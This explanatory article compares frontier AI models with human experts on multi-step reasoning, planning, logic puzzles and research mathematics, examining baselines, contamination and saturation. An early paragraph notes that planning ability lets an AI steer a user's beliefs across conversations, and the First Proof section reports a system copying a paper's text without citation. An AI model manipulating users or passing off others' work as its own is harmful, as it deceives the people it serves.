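# Frontier AI on multi-step reasoning and planning, compared with human experts

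## What does it mean to compare AI with people at reasoning and planning?

Multi-step reasoning is solving problems in which each step depends on the results of earlier steps. Planning is choosing a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. Researchers measure both abilities in artificial intelligence (AI) with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. They often compare the AI's score with a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same test. Companies like to use this comparison when they release a model, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) notes that they often suggest the model matches or beats college graduates or experts in a field. How much the comparison means depends a good deal on who the people were and what material the model had been exposed to before the test.

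Working out the last bus that will get you to a shop before it closes takes several steps of reasoning. Suppose the shop closes at 18:00, the bus ride takes 25 minutes, the walk from the stop takes ten, and buses leave on the hour and the half-hour. You have to be off the bus by 17:50, so you have to board by 17:25, which means catching the 17:00. An error in the first subtraction carries into every later step, which is why long problems are hard even when each step is easy. Someone who gets each step right 95% of the time and never catches a mistake will finish a 20-step problem correctly only about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20).

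Making tea is a small planning problem. In the starting state, the kettle is empty, the cup is in the cupboard, and the tea bag is in its tin. The goal is a cup of hot tea. Actions change the state, and some are possible only in certain states (nobody can pour from an empty kettle). A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one where the goal is met. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who cooks regularly in the same kitchen. That person can plan the steps of a set of recipes, and can also adapt when somebody moves the knives to another drawer. This kind of planning depends on knowing how the surroundings work. In some benchmarks the AI is given this knowledge in writing, and in others it has to discover it.

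Reasoning and planning both affect how much an AI could influence the people who use it. To change what someone believes or does over several conversations, an AI has to estimate what that person thinks now, plan a sequence of messages for their later effect, and revise the plan after each reply.

### Models, agents and harnesses

Most of the AI systems in these comparisons are large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and then produce text. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. For most of the past decade, developers improved models mainly through larger training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers now also improve models by training them to write out intermediate steps before answering and letting them work longer on each question.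 A model trained this way is called a reasoning model, and the steps it writes are called its chain of thought.

The same report gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then reinterprets each clue to fit, explaining that the white cube looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model tests a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settles on the coffee bean.

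The extra steps use computing power when the model answers, in addition to what training used. So a single model can have several scores, depending on how long it is allowed to work. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compared models at low and high effort settings with 50 people in a live one-hour competition. The game involved gathering evidence and then judging what it pointed to. With extended reasoning, models matched or exceeded the people at drawing conclusions from evidence, but not at choosing which evidence to gather. This suggests that more computation at answer time helps with some parts of a problem more than others.

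An agent is a model that acts in an environment over many turns and sees the result of each action. For example, it might run a program, read the error message and try again. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffolding, controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the model and harness together, because the two are increasingly hard to separate and users get the whole system anyway. They acknowledge that this can credit the model with what the harness adds, which is like judging a person more intelligent because they were handed a calculator. This problem has arisen in practice in the dispute over baselines and harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with unstated rules.

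### Who counts as the human

The general public is the natural comparison group for a claim about people in general. Burnell and colleagues propose giving a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions and tools. The AI's result then becomes a percentile, the share of the sample that it outperforms.

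Many tests compare AI with a narrower group of people. The journalist Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR, a Berkeley research group that measures what AI agents can do, hires programmers at $50 an hour or more. METR measures the length of a task by how long these programmers take, and a model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological skills relevant to biosecurity, uses a more highly qualified group, comparing models with the mean score of biologists who have a doctorate or equivalent industry experience.

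*TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at designing AI experiments, uses an even stricter human baseline. It recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience, many from places like OpenAI, NVIDIA and Oxford, and paid each for 4 to 16 hours of preparatory reading. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. An AI that scores below this baseline may still beat each of the 24 people overall, because the best attempts on different tasks may come from different people.

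Researchers also compare AI models with specialised software. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford HAI, compares language models with LAMA, a planning program that searches systematically through possible states. In the evidence-gathering game, the comparison was a program that played optimally. These comparisons show how far a model is from what specialised software can do, but not how it compares with people.

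An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Ten testers take a 100-point test on which an AI scores 72.

| Tester | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | public | public | public | public | public | public | skilled worker | skilled worker | expert | expert |
| Score | 22 | 38 | 41 | 51 | 58 | 66 | 68 | 74 | 79 | 91 |

| Yardstick | Its score | The AI, at 72, is |
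|---|---|---|
| Mean of the six members of the public | 46 | far above |
| Mean of all ten testers | 58.8 | above |
| Mean of the two skilled workers | 71 | just above |
| Eighth score from the bottom (80th percentile) | 74 | just below |
| Mean of the two experts | 85 | below |
| Best of the ten | 91 | far below |
| A program written for this kind of problem | 100 | far below |

A press release could truthfully cite any of these rows, though the percentile, which shows that the AI outscored seven of the ten testers, is harder to misuse. The rows also differ in how much one tester can change them. If tester A gave up after five minutes and was left out, the public's mean would rise from 46 to 50.8. If J had been ill that day, the best human score would have been 79. For a similar reason, Burnell and colleagues avoid using the sample's maximum, whose uncertainty is difficult to quantify.

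Real benchmarks differ in whose performance they use as the human baseline. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Stanford HAI uses the expert validators' score of 81.2%. On MMMU, which combines college-level questions with diagrams and tables, it uses the best human expert's score of 88.6%. Stanford HAI's summary chart rescales each baseline to 100%, which hides this difference. Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people online and set their "human" score at the 80th percentile, reasoning that low scores often reflected a lack of effort rather than ability. That choice is defensible, but it means that their report of people clearly beating five frontier models of 2025 refers to people who performed a good deal better than the typical participant.

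### How good the human numbers are

Wei and co-authors published a methodological review of human baselines in AI evaluation in 2025. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the observation that baselines are often unavailable or inconsistently measured. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, refers readers to the same review for guidance. The standard requires developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. It also warns that small samples, a common problem in this field, make baselines noisy. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the mean of two testers has a standard error of about 14 points, and the mean of 50 testers about 3.

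The best-documented case of poor human baselines is SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks from 2019 that was a standard benchmark before ChatGPT. The top systems beat the human score on six of the ten tasks. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined where the human scores came from. On almost all the tasks, people had answered only a sample of the questions, in one case just 3%, while the systems answered them all. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour and was not reported for one task. Some baselines were a majority vote among several workers, which tends to cancel individual mistakes, while one was an average of individual scores. Details of who the workers were and what training they had were often missing.

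Those systems are long obsolete, but the faults were in how human performance was measured, so better models don't fix them. The errors can favor either side. Bored, badly paid test-takers make the AI look better, while combining people's answers by majority vote makes it look worse.

Recent studies take more care when measuring human performance. For *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), researchers recruited 195 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, to solve school-level maths problems and grade answers to them. They paid a ten-cent bonus for each correct item and required everyone to pass three attention checks. To keep participants from using AI, a problem SuperGLUE's makers did not face, they disabled copying and pasting and threatened to reject anyone who used AI help. To detect AI use, the *ABC-Bench* researchers checked screenshots of their biologists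 at work and compared the submissions with answers from AI models.

Other researchers let the human participants use AI. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of building AI agents for business tasks, two people attempted each task using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The AI agent working alone did worse than the stronger of the two on most tasks, though neither side was consistently ahead. This comparison is probably the more useful one for an employer, but its "human baseline" is a person plus a frontier model, so the result shows what the person adds.

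### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to showing students the questions and answers before an exam. They may not memorise everything, but they will do better than students who saw nothing. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* lists the usual ways it happens. Training data collected from the web can include the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that reproduce the problems with solutions. Material for the later stages of training may imitate the benchmark's questions, and some developers add test items deliberately.

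SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software bugs for an AI to fix. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models (its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) for signs that they had seen the problems before. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or wording from the problem statement, for some tasks. OpenAI had little to gain from this finding, since it had created this version of the benchmark and was reporting high scores on it. The test shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this affected their scores. OpenAI did also find that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen.

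A benchmark score can overstate a model's reasoning ability even after exact copies of the test items are deleted from its training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examines semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose the same task as a test item in other words. Models trained on duplicates of some items could also improve on the benchmark's remaining items, but their scores on related benchmarks mostly did not change. They had improved more at that test than at reasoning. The researchers found semantic duplicates of major reasoning benchmarks in the data used to train Olmo 3, which are public. Outsiders cannot check the training data of most frontier models for such duplicates.

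The usual remedy is to keep the test questions private, and Burnell and colleagues also propose an audit by an independent third party. Other researchers replace the questions regularly. OpenAI recommends protecting published tests with passwords and including marker strings so that developers can filter the files out of their training data.

### Saturation

A benchmark saturates when top scores are so high that it no longer separates models. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, is a typical example. Lee reports that the best model scored 43.9% in 2020 and that GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024, frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93%. Scores can hardly go higher, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

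Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. They call this ratio R. The saturation index is exp(−R²), so it approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its uncertainty. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 88%. By their formula, the uncertainty is about 10 points, so R is 0.2 and the index is 0.96, which they class as "very high". If the fifth-best model scored 70%, the index would be 0.07.

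Of 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, but that count depends heavily on how saturation is calculated. The formula uses the square root of the number of questions to stop very large tests from dominating, whereas ordinary statistics would use the number itself. With the ordinary calculation, the saturation score of the 400-question test above drops from 0.96 to 0.44, which counts as moderate. In the paper's check, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category after this change, although the ranking from most to least saturated barely changed. The finding that older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tend to be more saturated seems solid. The paper also concludes that private test sets do not prevent saturation, but the evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Its proposed remedies include larger and harder tests, regular updates, published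 margins of error, and a rule set in advance for retiring a benchmark.

Whether a benchmark is saturated is a separate question from whether models have reached human level on it. Models' scores can bunch together far below the human baseline, or still differ clearly after passing it. Scores may also plateau because the test is flawed. OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, and 59.4% of them had serious defects, mostly tests that rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, enough to limit the score any model can earn legitimately.

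### Unequal budgets

People and models rarely work under the same limits. On LongBench v2, a test of understanding very long documents, human experts scored 53.7% and the best model 57.7%, according to Stanford HAI. The experts had 15 minutes per question. A model can process a book-length text in far less time, so the limit constrained only the experts, and the result shows who does better under time pressure. The biologists in *ABC-Bench* had up to five hours for each task, so their score is a much better guide to what an expert can do.

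The number of attempts also affects whether a comparison is fair. *ABC-Bench* ran each model ten times on each task and reported the mean, which is fair to both sides. If it had counted a task as solved when any of the ten runs succeeded, the models' scores would not be comparable with people's unless the people also got ten tries.

*TasteVal* comes closest to comparing experts and AI systems on equal terms. It gave both the same computing budget, time limit and AI model to write their code, so the difference between them lay in how they chose experiments and interpreted the results. When testers can't match the conditions, they can at least publish the time, cost and number of attempts behind each score.

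Good baselines also become expensive as tasks get longer. Lee calculates that one programmer's attempt at a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate, and many experienced programmers would have to quit their jobs to find the time.

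## Do models still fail on logic puzzles as the puzzles grow?

Logic puzzles avoid some of the problems that other benchmarks have. A program can generate new puzzles of any size and check every answer. The puzzles also require almost no knowledge of the world, so a lack of knowledge can't explain a drop in accuracy on larger ones.

### A small zebra puzzle

Many of these are constraint puzzles, in which the solver has to fill in a set of unknowns so that every rule holds at once. Sudoku is one, and the zebra puzzle is another. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, give a small example with three houses in a row, numbered from the left. Eric, Peter and Arnold live in them. One drinks milk, one water and one tea, and their hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening. There are six clues:

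1. Arnold does not live in house 1.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer does not live in house 1.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker does not live in house 2.

By clue 4, the milk drinker has a neighbour on the left, which rules out house 1. Clue 6 rules out house 2, so the milk drinker lives in house 3 and, by clue 2, is Eric. The cook must be in house 2. Arnold can't be in house 1 (clue 1) or in Eric's house, so he is in house 2 with the water. That leaves Peter and the tea for house 1. The photographer is not in house 1, and the cook is in house 2, so Eric is the photographer and Peter is the gardener.

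| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Peter | Arnold | Eric |
| Drink | tea | water | milk |
| Hobby | gardening | cooking | photography |

Without the clues, there are 3! = 6 ways to arrange the names across three houses, six for the drinks and six for the hobbies, which makes 216 candidate grids. N houses with M attributes have (N!)^M candidate grids, so six houses with six attributes have 720^6, or about 1.4 × 10^17.

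The number of candidate solutions is a crude measure of a zebra puzzle's difficulty, because a good clue eliminates most of them at once. Lin and colleagues added a second measure, the number of times that Z3, a general-purpose solver program, ran into a contradiction and had to back up. Puzzles with no such conflicts can usually be solved by working forward, as above, while those with many require guessing, finding the guess impossible and trying again.

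Zebra puzzles are also NP-complete. A filled-in grid is quick to check, and an efficient method for solving every zebra puzzle could be adapted to efficiently solve every other problem whose answers are quick to check. Nobody knows whether such a method exists. NP-completeness concerns the worst cases as puzzles grow without limit, so it is little help in judging how hard a particular six-house puzzle is.

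### Accuracy by size in early 2025

The ZebraLogic benchmark has 1,000 puzzles, 40 for each size from two houses with two attributes up to six with six. The generator starts from a random solution, lists the true clues about it, and removes clues for as long as a solver confirms that only one solution remains. Models earn credit only if every cell is right. These are the percentages solved, grouped by number of candidate grids:

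| Model | Under 10^3 | 10^3 to 10^6 | 10^6 to 10^10 | Over 10^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (reasoning) | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

The comparison slightly favors OpenAI's o1, because its result is the best of three runs. The two reasoning models are still far ahead on all but the smallest puzzles. An earlier version, o1-preview, generated about 5,300 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) of hidden reasoning per puzzle, roughly ten times as many as GPT-4o. It generated about 400 tokens per Z3 conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, but the number of tokens levelled off above 30 conflicts.

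Giving the model more attempts helped much less than letting it reason for longer, unless something could pick out the correct attempt. GPT-4o solved 31.7% of the puzzles in one try. Given 128 tries, it produced the correct grid at least once for 69.1% of them. But taking a majority vote over 32 tries solved only 38.0%, and asking the model to look for its own mistakes solved 33.0%. The model often produced the correct grid but couldn't recognise it, although a short program could have checked each grid against the clues. For the largest puzzles, even 128 tries included a correct grid only 7% of the time.

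Lin and colleagues called the decline a "curse of complexity" and suspected an inherent limit in the models of the time. Their table gives some reason to doubt this, since reasoning models could handle much larger puzzles before they too began to fail.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

A group at Apple made a stronger claim in June 2025, which newspapers reported. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be enlarged step by step. For each puzzle, the model had to write out a complete list of moves, which a simulator checked.

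| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Accuracy near zero from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never a larger on a smaller | 2^n − 1 moves | 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one gap | (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents; no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is there | Grows roughly in line with n | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
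| Blocks World | Restack blocks into a given order | Grows roughly in line with n | 30 blocks |

The thresholds varied somewhat between models. The main models tested were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, each paired with a version that did not reason at length, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Every model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better, and used less text. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on the largest ones.

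Three further observations made the paper famous. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though most of their budget was unused. Giving a model the solution method in the prompt, for Hanoi and Checker Jumping, hardly changed the puzzle size at which it failed. The length of the solution also did not predict where a model would fail. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, yet it went wrong around the fourth move of an 11-move river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few large river crossings in training because such puzzles are rare on the web.

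They concluded that reasoning models' problem-solving skills do not generalise beyond a certain complexity, and that the models' shrinking effort suggests a built-in limit on how far extra reasoning can help.

### Which objections hold

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days and credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen argued that the experiments' results reflected the design of the test.

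One correct objection is that the original study counted unsolvable river-crossing puzzles as failures. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Apple's revised version drops those cases and notes that models had mostly failed at three pairs, where a solution exists. The error therefore made the evidence look stronger than it was, but it didn't produce the result.

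The objection about output length holds only for very tall towers. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution of 4,095 moves takes about 41,000 tokens and fits within the 64,000-token limit, but a 13-disk solution of 8,191 moves does not. Apple's revision therefore stops at 12 disks. But models were already failing at eight disks, where the full list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit.

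Lawsen's fallback argument is that models deliberately cut long answers short, and he cites outputs that break off with a remark about length. This probably happened in some runs, but it does not fit well with the simulator's records. The typical eight-disk attempt made its first wrong move around move 40 or 50, which stopping early would not explain.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short computer program that solves the 15-disk tower. They nearly always succeeded, which shows that they knew the method, though there were too few trials for firm statistics. But the program is a textbook exercise, as Shojaee and colleagues note in their response, and they were testing whether a model could carry the method out. The two sides were to some extent measuring different abilities, because a model can know exactly how to solve a tower and still fail to write down 255 correct moves.

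### What the follow-up experiments found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the two disputed puzzles on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the tower puzzle, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, struggling from four disks. They made mostly legal moves but moved disks back and forth without solving the puzzle.

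Results on river-crossing puzzles were very different once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini solved crossings with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. It also had little trouble with two-seat boats, with which the models in Apple's study had failed at three pairs. The hard cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of this puzzle's difficulty.

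Another retest, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), allowed 30,000 tokens per tower. No answer reached that limit, which is further evidence that output length was not the main obstacle.

The best explanation for the Hanoi failures comes from *A model of errors in transformers* (2026). It used ten disks with shuffled labels, so that a memorised solution would be useless, and asked for only the first so many moves. The prompt gave a rule for choosing the disk: write the move's number in binary and find the last 1. Move 4 is 100 in binary, with its last 1 in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy fell with the number of moves in the way one would expect if small random slips were piling up, and the paper argues against a breakdown in reasoning. (How such slips compound matters even more for long work tasks.)

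This would also explain Apple's finding that supplying the method did not help. If a model can already produce the method but makes errors carrying it out, giving it the method again won't prevent those errors. Shojaee and colleagues do have a counterargument, which is that DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at about the same puzzle size when they reran it with the randomness in its word choice switched off. But that setting only makes the model choose its most likely next token every time, so it doesn't prevent errors where that token is wrong.

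If models fail because of occasional slips, catching the slips should fix the problem. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that combined language models with error-reducing methods and completed a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. A single model writing out one long answer remains much less reliable than this whole system. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that eight disks mark a fundamental limit. Apple's measurements on solvable puzzles are mostly sound, but the broad conclusion drawn from them seems too strong.

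### Larger and fresher puzzles

In newer tests, accuracy still falls as puzzles get larger or harder. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) generated new zebra puzzles and added five red herrings, clues that don't help with the solution. o3-mini solved 42% of its 4×5 puzzles. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), even a model trained specifically for logical deduction failed on 21.7% of the larger ZebraLogic puzzles, nearly double its error rate on smaller ones. In *TopoBench* (2026), a set of spatial puzzles, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 all did much worse on the hard level than on the easy one. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash are cheaper versions of their makers' flagships.

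The most informative test of leading models is *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, March 2026), which uses 300 puzzles of 20 kinds, including sudoku, selected from a large collection made by human puzzle designers. The community where the puzzles were published considers it rude to post solutions, so the answers are unlikely to be in the models' training data. With one attempt at each puzzle, GPT-5.2 solved one of the 300 without reasoning and 81 (27%) at its highest reasoning setting.

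Waugh then let models work as agents that could make a move, ask for a check of the board and learn which rule they had broken and where. On the same 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 20.2% to 56.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning rose from 0% to 30% on a smaller set of 30 puzzles. The typical attempt took 29 turns and 17 minutes, and the longest ran for over 14 hours. Technical failures such as time-outs affected more than a quarter of GPT-5.2's runs, so its score is approximate. Part of the gain also comes from the checker, which does work that a person with a pencil would have to do alone.

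Size predicted difficulty poorly here too. The number of moves in a solution explained only about 9% of the variation in difficulty, while how far the solution could be compressed, a measure of how repetitive it is, explained about 39%. This fits the river-crossing puzzles, where 100 pairs are manageable because the same few trips repeat.

Waugh's company, Approximate Labs, describes roughly half the benchmark as unsolved in its announcement, *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark* (2026). That estimate extrapolates from the 84 puzzles in the agent test and applies to the models of March 2026. Newer models have since replaced those, so the unsolved share today could be much smaller.

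The largest zebra puzzles so far come from Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*. Their ZebraExtreme set adds 400 puzzles with up to eight houses and ten attributes, or about 10^46 candidate grids. They tested open models, many of them small, so their results don't show where the strongest models fail.

### Solvers and people

Specialised software can solve large logic puzzles that chatbots fail. Min (2026), in *Mainstream AI Agents in a Logic Number Puzzle Contest*, gave ten free chatbots seven calcudoku puzzles, which combine a sudoku-like grid with arithmetic. Gemini's "Thinking" mode solved six. None solved the last, a 9×9 grid that Min's own program solved in 0.13 seconds. The test was small and used only free versions. The product built around the model also clearly mattered, since ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both ran GPT-5.2, but ChatGPT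 failed the second puzzle while Copilot solved four.

A model can also hand the search over to a solver. Skaisgiris and colleagues had models translate each clue into a formal constraint, and a solver then looked for grids that satisfied them all. A proper zebra puzzle has exactly one solution, so if the solver finds none or several, the translation must contain a mistake, and the model tries again. On the largest ZebraLogic puzzles, a small version of Qwen3 (four billion parameters) solved none alone and 51.5% with the solver. The remaining errors come mostly from misreading the clues, since the solver itself doesn't make mistakes. The method did not help every model, and a differently trained version of Qwen3 did about equally well without it.

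There are no scores for experts or ordinary people on ZebraLogic, ZebraExtreme, Apple's four puzzles or Pencil Puzzle Bench, so we can't compare models with people on them. I'd guess few people could write out 255 Hanoi moves without a board, but nobody in the dispute measured this. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts 21 kinds of puzzle into levels with names like "Human hard", but those levels come from the generator's settings for grid size and number of clues.

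The closest thing to expert data is a set of solving times in *Think Fast* (2026) from the top 100 players on a logic-puzzle website. The times are averages for each grid size, so they don't show how long each puzzle took or how often players got one wrong. The study also tested models without letting them write out their reasoning, although writing it out was what helped most on ZebraLogic. The study therefore can't show whether a frontier model working normally would beat a strong human solver on the same puzzles.

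## How do models compare with mathematicians, physicists and top forecasters?

Nobody has measured how experts do on the largest logic puzzles. Experts have taken part in the tests of advanced mathematics, physics and forecasting, but usually they wrote the problems and answers and did not take the test. In those cases, a model's score measures how often it reaches an answthat one specialist has already reached. Other specialists, seeing the same problems for the first time, might do much worse.

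### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* says that Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student, and that Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The model can run Python code it writes, for up to 30 seconds at a time, and then submits a final answer without having to prove it. This makes grading easy and objective, but it also lets a model score by finding a shortcut. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, on one problem, GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

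Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports human scores from a 2025 contest at MIT. About forty strong undergraduates and subject experts, in eight teams, had four and a half hours to work on 23 problems. They could use the internet but not generative AI. Seven problems were accessible to a good undergraduate, and the other 16 were Tier 3 problems in four specialised fields. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and the eight teams combined solved about 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved five problems (22%), each of which at least one team had also solved.

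The 35% figure favors the humans because it counts up to eight tries at each problem for them and only one for o4-mini. The 19% figure understates human ability because no team had experts in all four fields, and a team that divided up the problems could give each one less than an hour of one person's time. Epoch AI suggested a human baseline of 30% to 50% for the full benchmark, which has a larger share of easier problems than the contest did. But the same adjustment would put o4-mini at about 37%, and it actually scored 19% on the full benchmark, so the adjusted human figure isn't reliable either. Still, in the contest, a small model from spring 2025 roughly matched mixed teams of students and experts who were short of time.

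None of the contest problems came from Tier 4, so there is no human score to compare with the models' rapid progress there:

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | corrected | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | corrected | 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | corrected | 97.6% |

The first score is from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the last three are from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model. GPT-6.1 Sol then reached 100% in a run Epoch AI started on 29 September, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

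Part of the jump in scores between the two versions probably comes from repairs to the test. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the June version, corrected 12 of the roughly 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If all 19 had wrong official answers, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only a little over 60% on the original.

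OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems used for scoring, so its models may have trained on them. GPT-5.4 Pro showed little sign of this, solving 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, a difference that could be chance. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% is also reassuring. It equals 40 of the 41 problems left after seven were removed, so if Epoch AI still holds back some of those 41, Astra must have solved all of the held-back problems, or all but one.

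### First Proof

Mathematicians mostly produce proofs and have limited use for an answer without one. A group of them therefore started First Proof, a series of tests built on problems that researchers have solved but not yet published. In the first round, in February 2026, anyone could try the ten problems for a week. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that AI systems together solved at least six. It was sometimes hard to tell how much mathematicians had helped, and OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems it had used human judgement to pick the best of a few attempts.

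*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter second round. Mathematicians contributed ten new problems, each with a known proof of at most eight pages. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, gave each 24 hours and allowed no human input. Thirty specialists then refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

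The best system was ProofCouncil, a harness from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich, in which several companies' models check and improve ChatGPT's proofs. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that it solved six of the ten problems. First Proof's later figures imply seven, and Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives "six or seven". ProofCouncil's run cost about $3,200. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro without a harness cost $117 and solved fewer problems.

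Castelvecchi's headline is true, but the design of the test guaranteed it. Every problem was included because a mathematician had solved it, and the final ten were all problems that leading models had failed to solve when the organisers tested them for up to 30 minutes on each. The contributors had weeks or months to work on problems in their own specialities. One of them, who set a problem on von Neumann algebras (a branch of analysis), estimated that a strong graduate student in the subfield would need two or three weeks to solve it. A mathematician from another field, given the same 24 hours as the AI systems, would probably have solved very few of the ten.

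According to the referees' reports, where the proofs went wrong, the systems had often worked through routine steps in meticulous detail but justified the hardest one only by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that didn't contain the result. The systems did best on problems that resembled published work. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof from an earlier paper by the problem's contributor. One of them copied parts of the paper line by line, including the labels, without citing it. But a system also solved a problem about random processes with a new approach that impressed the referees.

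By October, the scores were clearly higher. In the third round, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own for $36 in total (First Proof, 2026). Each problem was solved by at least one of the five systems. Proofs could now be longer, up to 12 pages, so the improvement probably doesn't come from easier problems, though ten problems are too few to be sure. ProofCouncil had also switched to newer models, including Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). The one system built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, solved none of the problems. Citation was still a weakness, as only four of Astra's ten solutions credited earlier work adequately.

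### Open problems, with and without a mathematician's help

Mathematicians had already solved all of First Proof's problems. In 2026, AI has also proved results that no mathematician had proved, but a list of such results doesn't show how good the models are on their own. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) points out that companies announce their successes and not their failures, often don't publish the cost, and rarely show how much mathematicians steered the work.

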